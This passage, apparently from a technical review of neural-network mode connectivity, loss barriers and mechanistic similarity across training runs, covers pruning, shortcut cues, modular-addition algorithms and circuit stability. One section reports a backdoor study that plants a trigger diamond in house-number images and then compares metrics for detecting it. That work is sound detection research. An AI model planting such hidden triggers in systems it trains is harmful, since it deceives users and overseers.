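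Rescaling the signals in the averaged network to their normal size lowered the barrier from 76% to 20% for two matched ResNet-50s trained separately on ImageNet. The rescaled network no longer lies exactly on the straight line between the two sets of weights, so the result doesn't establish linear connectivity in the strict sense. But it shows that most of the original barrier came from shrunken signals, which a better pairing of neurons might not have fixed.

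Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have other symmetries besides the reordering of neurons. Their attention layers consist of several heads, each of which compares tokens and passes information between them. The heads can be reordered, like neurons. Tran and colleagues also describe a symmetry within each head. The score for how strongly one token attends to another depends on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, where W_Q and W_K are the query and key weights. Replacing W_Q by W_Q Uᵀ and W_K by W_K U⁻¹, for any invertible matrix U, leaves this product unchanged. The weights that carry the information have a similar symmetry.

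Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position. The rotation comes between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so most choices of U no longer cancel. The remaining choices rotate and rescale pairs of coordinates. In a head with 64 dimensions, this leaves U with 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. Tran and colleagues proved that, apart from exceptional cases, these transformations and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of such an attention layer.

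They then tested how much the extra symmetries affect the barrier. In six-layer models, they gave the first attention layer new random weights and trained only that layer, repeating this several times. Putting the heads in the best order left, on average, 62–91% of the original loss barrier, depending on the dataset and the position encoding. Aligning the inside of each head as well left only about 7–12%. An experimenter who only reordered the heads might have wrongly concluded that the solutions were different.

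When Tran and colleagues gave the whole model new random weights, they found linear connectivity only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or on three large text datasets, despite trying many head orders and seeds. They suggest that the loss surface may become too complex for linear connectivity as models and datasets grow, but say this is hard to prove because nobody has a complete list of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model, and there is generally no way to certify that a match is the best possible. Matching can therefore show that a low-loss line exists but can't rule one out.

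### Low barriers between unrelated runs

Some architectures produce low barriers without matching, even between runs that share no history. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which part of each layer is fixed in advance and identical in every run. The effective weights are F + D ⊙ W, where W is trainable, F is fixed, and D multiplies each trainable weight by a fixed factor, which can be zero. The fixed parts make the neurons differ before training starts, so a given feature may tend to end up in the same neuron in every run.

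Whether this happens depends on the data. Bürgin and colleagues give an example with four input values in which neuron 1 receives only the first and fourth, and neuron 2 receives only the second and third. The inputs vary in two directions, (1, ε, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, ε). To respond to the second direction with strength 1, neuron 2 needs a weight of 1, while neuron 1 needs a weight of 1/ε because it receives only the ε in the fourth value. With ε = 0.1, neuron 1 would need a weight of 10. Training tends to favour small weights, so neuron 2 will usually learn this feature. With ε = 1, both neurons need a weight of 1, and the symmetry holds on the actual data even though the two neurons have different connections.

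Restricting connections in this way is often too weak to give neurons consistent roles, because real inputs tend to spread the same information over many values. Large fixed weights F work better, and they also keep the barrier low for a second reason. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so for one layer and one input, averaging the weights averages the outputs exactly unless a neuron is active in one network and inactive in the other. Such mismatches are rare when the fixed weights are much larger than the trainable ones, because the fixed weights then mostly determine which neurons are active. Bürgin and colleagues bound the resulting error by a quantity proportional to β^(3/2), where β is the relative size of the trainable part.

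In a network of this kind, a fresh run might pass the barrier test without any matching, so a low barrier would be poor evidence that a perturbed run had returned to the same solution. The barrier test needs a re-run baseline for the same architecture, just as CKA does.

### Curved paths

The test requires a straight line, even though training doesn't move in one, because allowing curved paths would make it far too easy to pass. Earlier researchers had found curved paths of nearly constant loss between image classifiers with different starting weights, and Frankle and colleagues expected such paths to exist between all the networks in their study, including the pairs with the highest barriers.

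Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended this to a model that generates images and one that matches images with captions. For each model, they trained two networks from different seeds and built a path between them. At each step, their method moves some layers of the current network a little towards the other network, restores the usual spread of the weights, and trains until the loss is low again. Repeating this produced a series of low-loss networks that ended close to the second one, though the distance did not reach zero in several layers. Because training corrects the path whenever the loss gets too high, the method's success is weak evidence that the two networks had anything in common.

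In an extreme theoretical case, a network with one hidden neuron and no activation function outputs w₂w₁x, so it reproduces its input if and only if w₁w₂ = 1. These solutions form the two branches of a hyperbola. No path of zero loss connects (1, 1) to (−1, −1), because it would have to pass through w₁ = 0, where the output is always 0.

In a network with two or more hidden neurons, reordering them can move the weights from one branch of zero-loss solutions to the other. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves this for linear networks with invertible weight matrices. The sign of a determinant separates the branches, and swapping two neurons reverses that sign. After a suitable reordering, a path of zero loss connects any two perfect solutions. A test that allows both curved paths and reordered neurons would therefore count every perfect solution as a return,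 so it would be no stricter than checking that the losses match.

### What a zero barrier leaves open

A low barrier describes only the line between two networks, so it doesn't show that the whole region around them has low loss. For example, if the earlier network with output w₂w₁x has a target of 0 for every input, its mean squared loss on inputs 1 and −1 is (w₁w₂)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The lines from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1) therefore have no barrier, but the loss rises to 1/16 at (½, ½), the midpoint between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

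Two perturbed runs that are each linearly connected to the reference may still have a loss barrier between them. To support the claim that a group of runs share one convex region, in which every average of the networks has low loss, an experimenter has to test pairs of perturbed runs too, and preferably averages of three or more networks.

A spike in loss could also be missed if it is narrower than the gap between tested points, which is about 3.4% of the line with 30 evenly spaced points. The peaks that Kiss and colleagues describe in *BUMP* ("Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak") are in test accuracy, not loss. In ResNet-20 networks of 16 times the usual width, moving 10% of the way towards a matched partner raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Without matching, the same move lowered it by 0.07 points, and moves in random directions had almost no effect.

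Kiss and colleagues used 25 points per line and describe the accuracy curves as smooth, which makes hidden spikes less plausible for these networks but doesn't rule them out in others. Evaluating more points takes little compute, so an experimenter whose conclusion depends on a barrier of zero can use a finer grid.

The loss can also be flat along a line while the curvature around the line changes. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) built curved low-loss paths between image classifiers trained from different seeds. They then measured the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights move off the path. The loss was often lower in the interior of the path than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends.

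Curvature matters because training is noisy. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights keep jittering around the bottom of the valley. Di Carlo and colleagues illustrate the effect with the loss

V(x, y) = ½ · g(y) · x²

where y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from its floor, and g(y) is the steepness of the walls. On the floor, x is zero and the loss is the same for every y, so nothing pushes the network along the valley. Noise keeps x away from zero, though, and the loss at a given x is higher where the walls are steeper. On average this pushes the network towards gentler walls, with a force proportional to −T · g′(y)/g(y), where T is the strength of the noise. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch increases T.

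To observe this force in real networks, they started training at points inside a path and repeatedly moved the weights back to the nearest point on it. The networks drifted to the ends of the path, and did so faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates. Near one end, they even drifted in a direction of increasing loss.

The previous section described families of solutions with equal loss, along which the gradient can't push a network back. If the curvature differs along the family, noise can, because it drives the weights towards the flatter end. A perturbation that pushes a run a little way along a flat valley may therefore fade. But if the perturbed run has already settled at a different end, noise tends to keep it there, even when the barrier in loss is zero.

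Di Carlo and colleagues found evidence of the second effect when they repeated Frankle and colleagues' branching experiment with ResNet-20. The rise in loss between the two copies disappeared once the split came late enough, but a rise in curvature remained for even later splits. So two copies can be linearly connected by the usual test even when ordinary training is unlikely to take one to the other.

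The evidence for a restoring force is fairly indirect. Without the repeated corrections, the networks moved off the path in other directions, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary perturbed run would come back. The algorithm that builds the paths might also favour ones with unusual curvature, as Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge, although straight lines showed a similar pattern. The force also depends on noise, so it should weaken late in training, when the learning rate is usually low.

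### Returning after pruning

A pruned network can never return to the exact weights of its unpruned reference because its removed weights stay at zero. However well it retrains, its distance from the reference is at least the norm of the removed weights. Experimenters therefore need another reference with the same connections as the pruned network.

The usual experiment trains a full network, removes the smallest weights, resets the remaining ones to their values from an earlier step, and trains again. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) introduced this procedure with a reset to step 0. Small pruned networks trained well from their original starting weights but did worse from new random ones. A "winning ticket" is a pruned network that can match the full network's accuracy when trained from its original starting weights. Later researchers found that resetting to step 0 failed on larger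 networks.

Frankle and colleagues used their branching experiment to explain the difference. They trained two copies of each pruned network with different data orders and measured the barrier between them. The table compares when the full and pruned networks became stable. Its last column gives the accuracy lost, relative to the full network, when the remaining weights were reset to their values at step 0.

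| Network | Full network stable from | Pruned network stable from | Accuracy lost after reset to step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | start | start | 0.1 points |
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 (3%) | step 500 (0.8%) | 3.2 points |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) | 2.4 points |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) | 2.4 points |

Resetting the weights to a slightly later step made the pruned versions of the larger networks stable, and they began to reach full accuracy at nearly the same reset step. Lower learning rates at the start of training also made pruned versions of ResNet-20 stable and accurate from step 0. This is good evidence that stability and accuracy go together in heavily pruned networks, but not that one causes the other. With more than 80% of its weights left, ResNet-20 reached full accuracy even when the removed weights were chosen at random.

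Stability shows that two retrained copies end in the same region, but not which region. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) compared retrained networks with the pruning solution, the finished sparse network whose connections the retrained networks reuse. They trained these networks from either the early weights of the original run or new random weights, with five seeds for each. The results below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 80% of the weights removed. Networks pruned separately with other seeds provide a re-run baseline.

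| Network | Test accuracy | Distance from pruning solution | Predictions that differ from pruning solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from early weights | 75.73% | 39 | 9.4% |
| Trained from random weights | 71.16% | 216 | 20.3% |
| Separately pruned networks | 75.65% | – | 16.2% |

The networks retrained from early weights were linearly connected to the pruning solution, so they had returned to it by the barrier test. A clear barrier separated the pruning solution from the networks trained from random weights. LeNet showed the same pattern. The retrained networks also disagreed with the pruning solution less than the baseline, so their predictions had returned in the relative sense. They still differed from it on nearly one prediction in ten, so two linearly connected networks can disagree by that much.

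Evci and colleagues conclude that the retrained networks share the pruning solution's basin, but they define a basin as a set of points that are each linearly connected to at least one other point in the set. Under this definition, two pairs of connected networks would count as one basin even with high loss barriers between the pairs. Their measurements support the narrower claim that loss stays low along the straight line from each retrained network to the pruning solution.

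Networks with random starting weights had the same connections but ended elsewhere, so the shared connections were not enough to bring a network back. This fits Bürgin and colleagues' analysis, in which removing connections often fails to give neurons consistent roles. The early weights were also needed, and Evci and colleagues suggest this explains why, in some older results, pruned networks still trained well when they kept only the signs of their starting weights, but not when the weights were shuffled. If a change is small enough to leave the network in the same basin, training should lead back to the pruning solution.

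Retraining after pruning is still weaker evidence of robust convergence than an ordinary paired-run experiment. The experimenter removes the weights that were smallest at the end of the first run, so the choice of which connections to keep contains information about where that run finished. A run that recovers from a random perturbation partway through training does so without that information.

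## Shared mechanisms

Two networks can match in loss, predictions and representations, with no loss barrier between them, and still rely on different features of the input. Experimenters can't detect this with ordinary test data if the features always occur together, so they change the input or an internal part of each network and compare how the networks react. For example, they may give a photograph a new background or set one neuron's activation to zero. Two networks share a mechanism if they react alike to such changes. Experimenters can test only some changes, however, and the networks may react differently to one that nobody tried.

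### Two cues that always agree

For example, two networks could each have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden value, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is also the output. One network has weights (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1). The target y is 1 or −1, and x₁ = x₂ = y in all the training data.

The networks with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both output y on every training example, so their losses are zero and their predictions never disagree. Their hidden values are identical, so their CKA is 1. The network a fraction α of the way from the first to the second has weights (1 − α, α) and outputs (1 − α)y + αy = y, so there is no loss barrier between them. New data of the same kind would not distinguish them, because x₁ and x₂ would still be equal.

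If x₂ is flipped to equal −y, the (1, 0) network still outputs y, but the (0, 1) network outputs −y and gets every answer wrong. The networks between them output (1 − 2α)y. Their squared error is 4α², which rises from 0 to 4 along a line where the training loss is flat.

A perturbation during training can produce the same kind of difference. Since x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, both weights get the same gradient, so w₁ − w₂ stays constant during training. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5). If an experimenter adds 0.4 to w₁ partway through, training brings the sum of the weights to 1 but leaves their difference at 0.4, so the run ends at (0.7, 0.3). The loss recovers completely, but if the sign of x₂ is flipped, the reference model outputs 0 and the perturbed model outputs 0.4y.

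Weight decay would slowly remove this difference. If it shrinks both weights by 0.1% per step, a difference of 0.4 falls to about 0.15 after 1,000 steps. In this example, the data loss is enough to restore the predictions, but restoring the mechanism requires weight decay.

### Planted cues in image classifiers

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) formally defines when two networks share mechanisms. The definition assumes that independent factors, such as shape and background, generate each image. An intervention gives one factor a new value and leaves the others unchanged. A network is invariant to an intervention if its average loss stays the same, and two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions.

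By this definition, the (1, 0) and (0, 1) networks are dissimilar, because each is invariant to changes in the cue that the other relies on. But the definition depends only on whether a network reacts, not how strongly. The networks at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3) both react to changes in either cue, so they count as similar. An experimenter looking for small effects of a perturbation should also report the loss under each intervention.

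Lubana and colleagues argue that changing one factor at a time is enough, since a network that is invariant to each of two changes must be invariant to both together. Their proof assumes that the network stays invariant on inputs that have already been changed, which can fail if cues are redundant. Suppose a network takes a majority vote of three cues that always agree in the training data. Flipping any one cue doesn't change the answer, but flipping two reverses it. It is therefore worth running extra tests that change several cues at once.

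"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" reports experiments on networks trained on images with an added cue that indicated the class. In CIFAR-10, the cue was a box three pixels wide, whose position depended on the class. In CIFAR-100, the box's colour gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. In a third dataset, each CIFAR-10 picture was joined to a picture of clothing, with each CIFAR-10 class always paired with the same clothing class. The networks were then tested on images with the cue, without it, with a random cue, and with the cue kept but the rest of the image replaced.

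One experiment trained networks on images containing a box that helped predict the class, then fine-tuned them on images without the box. With a small or medium learning rate, most fine-tuned networks stayed linearly connected to the originals and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, the networks learned to ignore the box, and a barrier separated them from the originals. When the box had predicted the class perfectly, a barrier appeared even at a small learning rate, because those networks had learned nothing else about the images and had to learn a new mechanism during fine-tuning.

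The size of the effect is clear from networks trained with the box on 60% of CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without it. The second method in the table, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately creates a loss barrier between the old and new weights. It also pulls each class's average representation with the box towards its average without the box.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
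|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the class | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, image replaced | 90.1% | 8.75% |

The last row gives the share of answers that matched the box. The two networks differ by less than 2 points on images without a box, so their accuracy on clean data would hardly distinguish them, but they differ by 56 points on images with a box in a random position.

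Most of the method's effect comes from the barrier. Removing the term that creates it raised the share of answers matching the box on replaced images from 8.75% to 24.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.6% to 81.6% on CIFAR-100. Removing the term that pulls the averages together hardly changed this share on CIFAR-10. With the box on 80% of the training images, for example, the share was 9.72% without that term and 9.68% with the full method. The term mattered more in the third dataset, where some networks trained without it learned to avoid the answer that matched the cue.

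### Whether a barrier reveals a different mechanism

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks are not linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, they must use different mechanisms. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove the converse, that networks with different mechanisms are not linearly connected. The proof covers only cues of different complexity. A cue is simple if a single threshold separates the classes, and complex if the classes alternate several times along it.

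The theorem's network averages the outputs of its ReLU neurons. As the weights move along a straight line between two networks, each neuron's output can bend upwards where the neuron switches on or off, but never downwards. The average can stay constant only if no neuron's output bends, so for every training input, corresponding neurons must be on in both networks or off in both. Lubana and colleagues argue that cues of different complexity require different patterns of active neurons, and that no reordering of the neurons can make the patterns match.

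Their simulations fit this. Networks could be linearly connected if they relied on the same cue, though this required reordering when the cue was complex, but not if they relied on cues of different complexity. When both cues predicted the answer, networks learned only the simple one.

The two-cue example shows why the restriction to different complexity matters. Its cues are equally simple, and there is no barrier between the (1, 0) and (0, 1) networks even though their mechanisms differ. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that solutions of a linear problem always connect in this way. They expect such cases to be rare in practice because gradient descent tends to learn all equally simple cues together, as in the run that ends at (0.5, 0.5). A perturbation could still shift the balance between cues, as in the shift to (0.7, 0.3).

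The conjecture's allowance for symmetries is necessary. In the earlier example, relu(x) − relu(−x), swapping the two neurons created a barrier between networks that compute the same function, so that barrier is not evidence of different mechanisms. Neurons must also be matched before comparing how the networks respond to internal changes, because disabling the first neuron removes the positive half of the function in one network and the negative half in the other. After matching, disabling corresponding neurons has the same effect in both networks.

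Lubana and colleagues consider symmetries other than neuron order unimportant, because ordinary training rarely produces the weights those symmetries would generate. This is doubtful for transformers, since Tran and colleagues had to align the inside of each attention head to remove most of the barrier. The conjecture is also hard to refute, because a barrier that remains after matching could mean that the mechanisms differ or that the algorithm missed a better match.

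A barrier that remains after matching is a good reason to check whether the perturbed run changed mechanism, but the lack of a barrier is only weak evidence that the mechanism stayed the same.

### Language models that follow different shortcuts

Differences in mechanism also arise without planted cues. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of the same pretrained BERT model, changing only the seed, which set the data order and the starting weights of the final classification layer. In one task, MNLI, the model judges whether the first of two sentences implies the second.

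A model can do well on MNLI by checking whether the two sentences in a pair share the same words. This shortcut usually gives the same answer as the sentences' meaning, but it fails on a pair such as "The teacher thanked the student" and "The student thanked the teacher". The diagnostic test HANS contains many such pairs, so a model's score on it shows how far the model relies on shared words.

Models with high scores on these pairs were linearly connected to each other, as were models with low scores. The loss on ordinary MNLI data rose along the line between a high-scoring model and a low-scoring one. Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering of neurons within each attention head that would align the models better and found none. They may have missed one, but a difference in neuron order is an unlikely explanation for the rise in loss.

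"Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies" sorts models into groups using the convexity gap, a stricter measure than the loss barrier. The convexity gap is the largest barrier on any segment of the straight line between two models' weights. Suppose the loss is 1.0 at both ends, falls to 0.5 a quarter of the way along, rises to 0.9 in the middle and falls to 0.5 again before the far end. The loss never rises above its value at the ends, so the usual barrier is zero, but the convexity gap is 0.4. A model's group predicted its HANS score much better than the sharpness of its minimum did.

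Neither MNLI group had learned the task properly. The larger group used sentence structure and avoided the shared-words shortcut, but it more often judged that the first sentence entailed the second if the second was a grammatical unit of the first. The smaller group treated sentences more like unordered sets of words. In addition to their differences on the diagnostic test, the groups differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary data.

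Juneja and colleagues found similar groups in a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. During fine-tuning, some models near the boundary moved from the shortcut group to the better one, while models near the center of either group became more firmly part of it. If this holds more generally, a perturbation of a given size would be more likely to change a model's final mechanism near a boundary than near a center. The experiment varied only the seed, so it doesn't test this directly.

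### Reading the algorithm for modular addition

For a few small tasks, researchers can read the learned algorithm from the network and compare algorithms directly. The standard example is modular addition, where the network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by n. With n = 12, 5 + 9 gives 2, as on a clock face.

Networks trained to add numbers modulo n usually represent each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle θ_a = 2πfa/n. The frequency f is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers go round the circle, and one network typically uses several frequencies. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) argued that different networks combine the points for the two numbers being added in different ways.

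- In the clock account, the network adds the angles and obtains (cos(θ_a + θ_b), sin(θ_a + θ_b)).
- In the pizza account, it adds the coordinates and obtains (cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b).

For 5 + 9 with n = 12 and f = 1, the angles are 150° and 270°. Adding them gives 420°, or 60°, which is the position of 2. Adding the coordinates instead gives a point at 210°, halfway between the two angles, and later layers can double that angle to reach 60°. The point's distance from the origin is 2 · |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the numbers are. For 2 and 8, which are opposite each other, the distance is zero, so this frequency provides no information about the sum.

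Zhong and colleagues attributed the clock to networks with ordinary attention and the pizza to networks whose attention was fixed to be uniform. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, disagree. They start from the earlier finding that a first-layer neuron's input is well approximated by cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ), where φ and ψ are phases specific to that neuron. If the phases are equal, this becomes

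cos φ · (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) − sin φ · (sin θ_a + sin θ_b)

Every neuron with that frequency is then a weighted sum of the same two pizza coordinates, so all possible inputs lie on a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons are weighted sums of four coordinates (cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b), and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case produces a clock in the first layer.

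Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then checked the phases in 703 trained networks with one hidden layer. The phases were mostly equal under both kinds of attention, and also in a network that added the two embedded numbers. In the example networks, including a "clock" network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' collection, two directions explained over 99% of the variation within a frequency, as expected for a disc. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, formed a torus.

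This is strong evidence that the clock and the pizza are not two separate algorithms in these networks. The two kinds of attention still differed slightly, and with so many networks the difference was statistically significant. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count the torus as part of the same family, because flattening a torus in the right way gives the disc. That seems more debatable, since torus networks respond about equally to all pairs of numbers, while disc networks respond more weakly when the numbers are far apart on the circle. Whether torus and disc networks share a mechanism depends on how detailed the description is.

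If nearly every seed learns a disc, finding one in a perturbed run is no evidence that the run returned to its reference solution. The frequencies the network uses are more informative. With n = 59, as in these experiments, there are 29 distinct frequencies. If a network used four of them and every choice were equally likely, a fresh run would match all four about once in 24,000 attempts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues relabel the numbers so that groups of neurons with different frequencies look alike. This helps in finding a common algorithm, but testing for a return requires comparing the original frequencies.

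### Comparing functions through their weights

Tests on inputs can miss a mechanism that responds only to unusual inputs. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called tensor similarity, which compares two networks' functions using only their weights. They set three requirements for such a measure:

- The score should not depend on a sample of data.
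- It should not change when the weights change but the function stays the same, as when neurons swap places.
- Researchers should be able to calculate it efficiently for large networks.

One approach is to restrict the network to bilinear layers, in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs instead of applying a function such as ReLU. The layer's output is therefore a polynomial in the inputs, and a finite table of coefficients, or tensor, describes it completely.

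Two different tables can still describe the same polynomial. One might have a coefficient of 3 for x₁x₂ and 1 for x₂x₁, while another has 2 for each, and both give 4x₁x₂. Averaging the coefficients over the order of the inputs removes this ambiguity. After that, two layers compute the same function if and only if their tables are equal, even if their weights differ. Stacking layers makes the full table enormous, so the method works through the layers one at a time without writing out the full table.

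In the version that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use, the similarity of two networks f and g is

E[f(x) · g(x)] / √(E[‖f(x)‖²] · E[‖g(x)‖²])

where E is the average over all inputs x drawn from a standard bell curve. For polynomials, they can calculate this average exactly from the coefficients without sampling any inputs. The score is 1 if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

The two-cue networks are simple polynomials, so the formula applies to them. The (1, 0) and (0, 1) networks are identical on the training data, but their similarity is 0 because x₁ and x₂ are unrelated in random inputs. The reference at (0.5, 0.5) and the perturbed run at (0.7, 0.3) have a similarity of about 0.93.

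Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a backdoor, a hidden rule that only a particular trigger activates. Partway through training a network on photographs of house numbers, they stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labelled those images 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of stamped images and classified 81% of clean test images correctly. For each measure, they calculated the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change, minus the average between checkpoints on opposite sides.

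| Measure | Separation between checkpoints before and after the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on clean images barely detected the backdoor. Comparing them on images stamped with the trigger worked best, but that requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity was the best measure that didn't require the trigger, and it also showed which output had changed. The measures have different scales, so their order means more than the exact gaps between the numbers.

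The method doesn't require choosing a dataset, but it still gives some inputs more weight than others. Most inputs drawn from a bell curve look like random noise rather than photographs, so two networks could agree on every realistic image and still score low because they treat noise differently. Covering such inputs helps when looking for a hidden trigger, but after an ordinary perturbation the score may count differences that never matter in use.

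The restriction to polynomial networks is more serious, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge, because most leading models contain non-polynomial functions. They cite growing evidence that multilinear networks can perform about as well, and trained a small two-layer language model of this type. For a standard transformer or ReLU network, an experimenter still has to choose which inputs or internal parts to change.

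### Features and circuits across seeds

In larger networks, researchers look for smaller pieces of a mechanism, such as features and circuits. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that represents something recognizable, such as a percent sign. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce one behaviour. An experimenter has to know how often features and circuits recur in ordinary re-runs before judging whether a perturbed run has kept them.

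The evidence that models share mechanisms is mixed. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that similar circuits recur across models and scales, such as induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict what followed it. *Position* (2026) points out that researchers who find a circuit in one model usually don't know whether it exists with another seed or at earlier training steps. It also cites work in which the heads most important for telling word senses apart were in different layers for different seeds. These findings are compatible because the same kind of circuit can form in different places.

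Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how closely attention heads match across training runs. They trained 50 copies of each language model with two to eight layers and five copies of each 12-layer model, changing only the seed. For each head, they recorded how strongly every token attended to the others, then looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best match was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth.

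Redundancy may explain part of this pattern. Heads in the early and late layers resembled each other within a single network, so it was easy to find a close match in another network. Heads in the middle layers were more distinct. Longer prompts also lowered the similarity sharply, so a score from short prompts can make heads look more stable than they are. However, the unstable heads in deeper layers tended to have more influence than others in the same layer.

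Weight decay made attention heads considerably more consistent between seeds. A possible reason, as in the two-cue example, is that weight decay favours one solution among many that fit the data equally well. Bali and colleagues tested weight decay because they had found that layers with larger query weights were less stable.

Sparse autoencoders bring a separate difficulty, because two of them trained on the same model can learn different features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model and data with different seeds. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other list. Only 42% of 32,768 features were shared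 for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35% of the features in any one list appeared in none of the others.

The language model never changed in these experiments, so the missing features reflect the unreliability of the autoencoders rather than variation in the network. An autoencoder trained on a perturbed run and another trained on its reference could therefore share few features even if the two networks were identical. Their overlap should be compared with the overlap between two autoencoders trained on the same network. Older autoencoders with a different sparsity penalty were more consistent, and so were smaller ones.

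The missing features also matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features which recur across autoencoders carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The features that did not recur had little effect individually, but together they reflected structure that did. For example, two autoencoders may describe the same plane using pairs of axes that are rotated relative to each other. Comparing the planes would then show agreement that comparing the axes would miss.

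The circuit a method finds also depends on the data and on chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this on four tasks and three models by changing surface details of a task, such as the number of people in a sentence, and searching for a circuit again. A circuit transferred fully in fewer than half of the 136 pairs of variants. An experimenter should therefore use the same prompts for both runs.

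*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a more stable circuit search. Over 40 repetitions on an image classifier, the circuits for the same class overlapped by 97% on average. The repetitions changed the search seed but not the training seed, so this result concerns the reliability of the search. In a paired-run experiment, a reliable search would make it easier to attribute differences between the two networks' circuits to the networks themselves.

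### One network, many explanations

Even a perfectly reliable search may find more than one explanation of a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

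One study found 85 circuits in a single network that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly on their own. Reading the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, gave an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. That makes roughly 45,500 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible with each other.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and searched for it in the network. XOR can be written as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and these require different intermediate steps. To test whether a group of neurons carries out a step, researchers replace its activations with those from another input and check whether the output changes as it should under the algorithm. The search covered two algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed this test perfectly, including at least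 one for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

In a paired-run experiment, a researcher might find one algorithm in the reference run and another in the perturbed run even though both networks contain both algorithms. The difference would then come from where the researcher happened to look.

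One pragmatic reply that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation needs only to predict and control the network's behaviour, so having several is harmless. Another is to require more of an explanation, for example that it account for every internal state and justify each part it leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because size did not single out one explanation in their experiments. Large models trained on rich data may be less ambiguous than toy networks, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who believes this should show why.

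The pragmatic reply works fairly well for comparing runs, because the comparison doesn't require a unique explanation. The experimenter can take one explanation that fits the reference run and test it the same way on the perturbed run. If it fails, something has changed, even if other explanations also fit the reference run. Passing is weaker evidence that the run returned to the same solution, because networks that differ elsewhere could also pass, so more tests would be needed.

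### Recovery after a perturbation

None of these studies disturbs a network's weights partway through training and then tests whether the same mechanism returns, so their evidence on recovery is indirect.

The closest experiment changes the training data instead. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear network on images of house numbers covering all ten digits, continued training without the 9s, and then put them back. Measured by tensor similarity, the part of the network that recognizes 9 changed when the images were removed and again resembled its earlier form after they were restored. So a network can rebuild a lost mechanism in much the same form. But the restored images taught the network to recognize 9, whereas a perturbed run in the two-cue example gets no signal that its mechanism has shifted.

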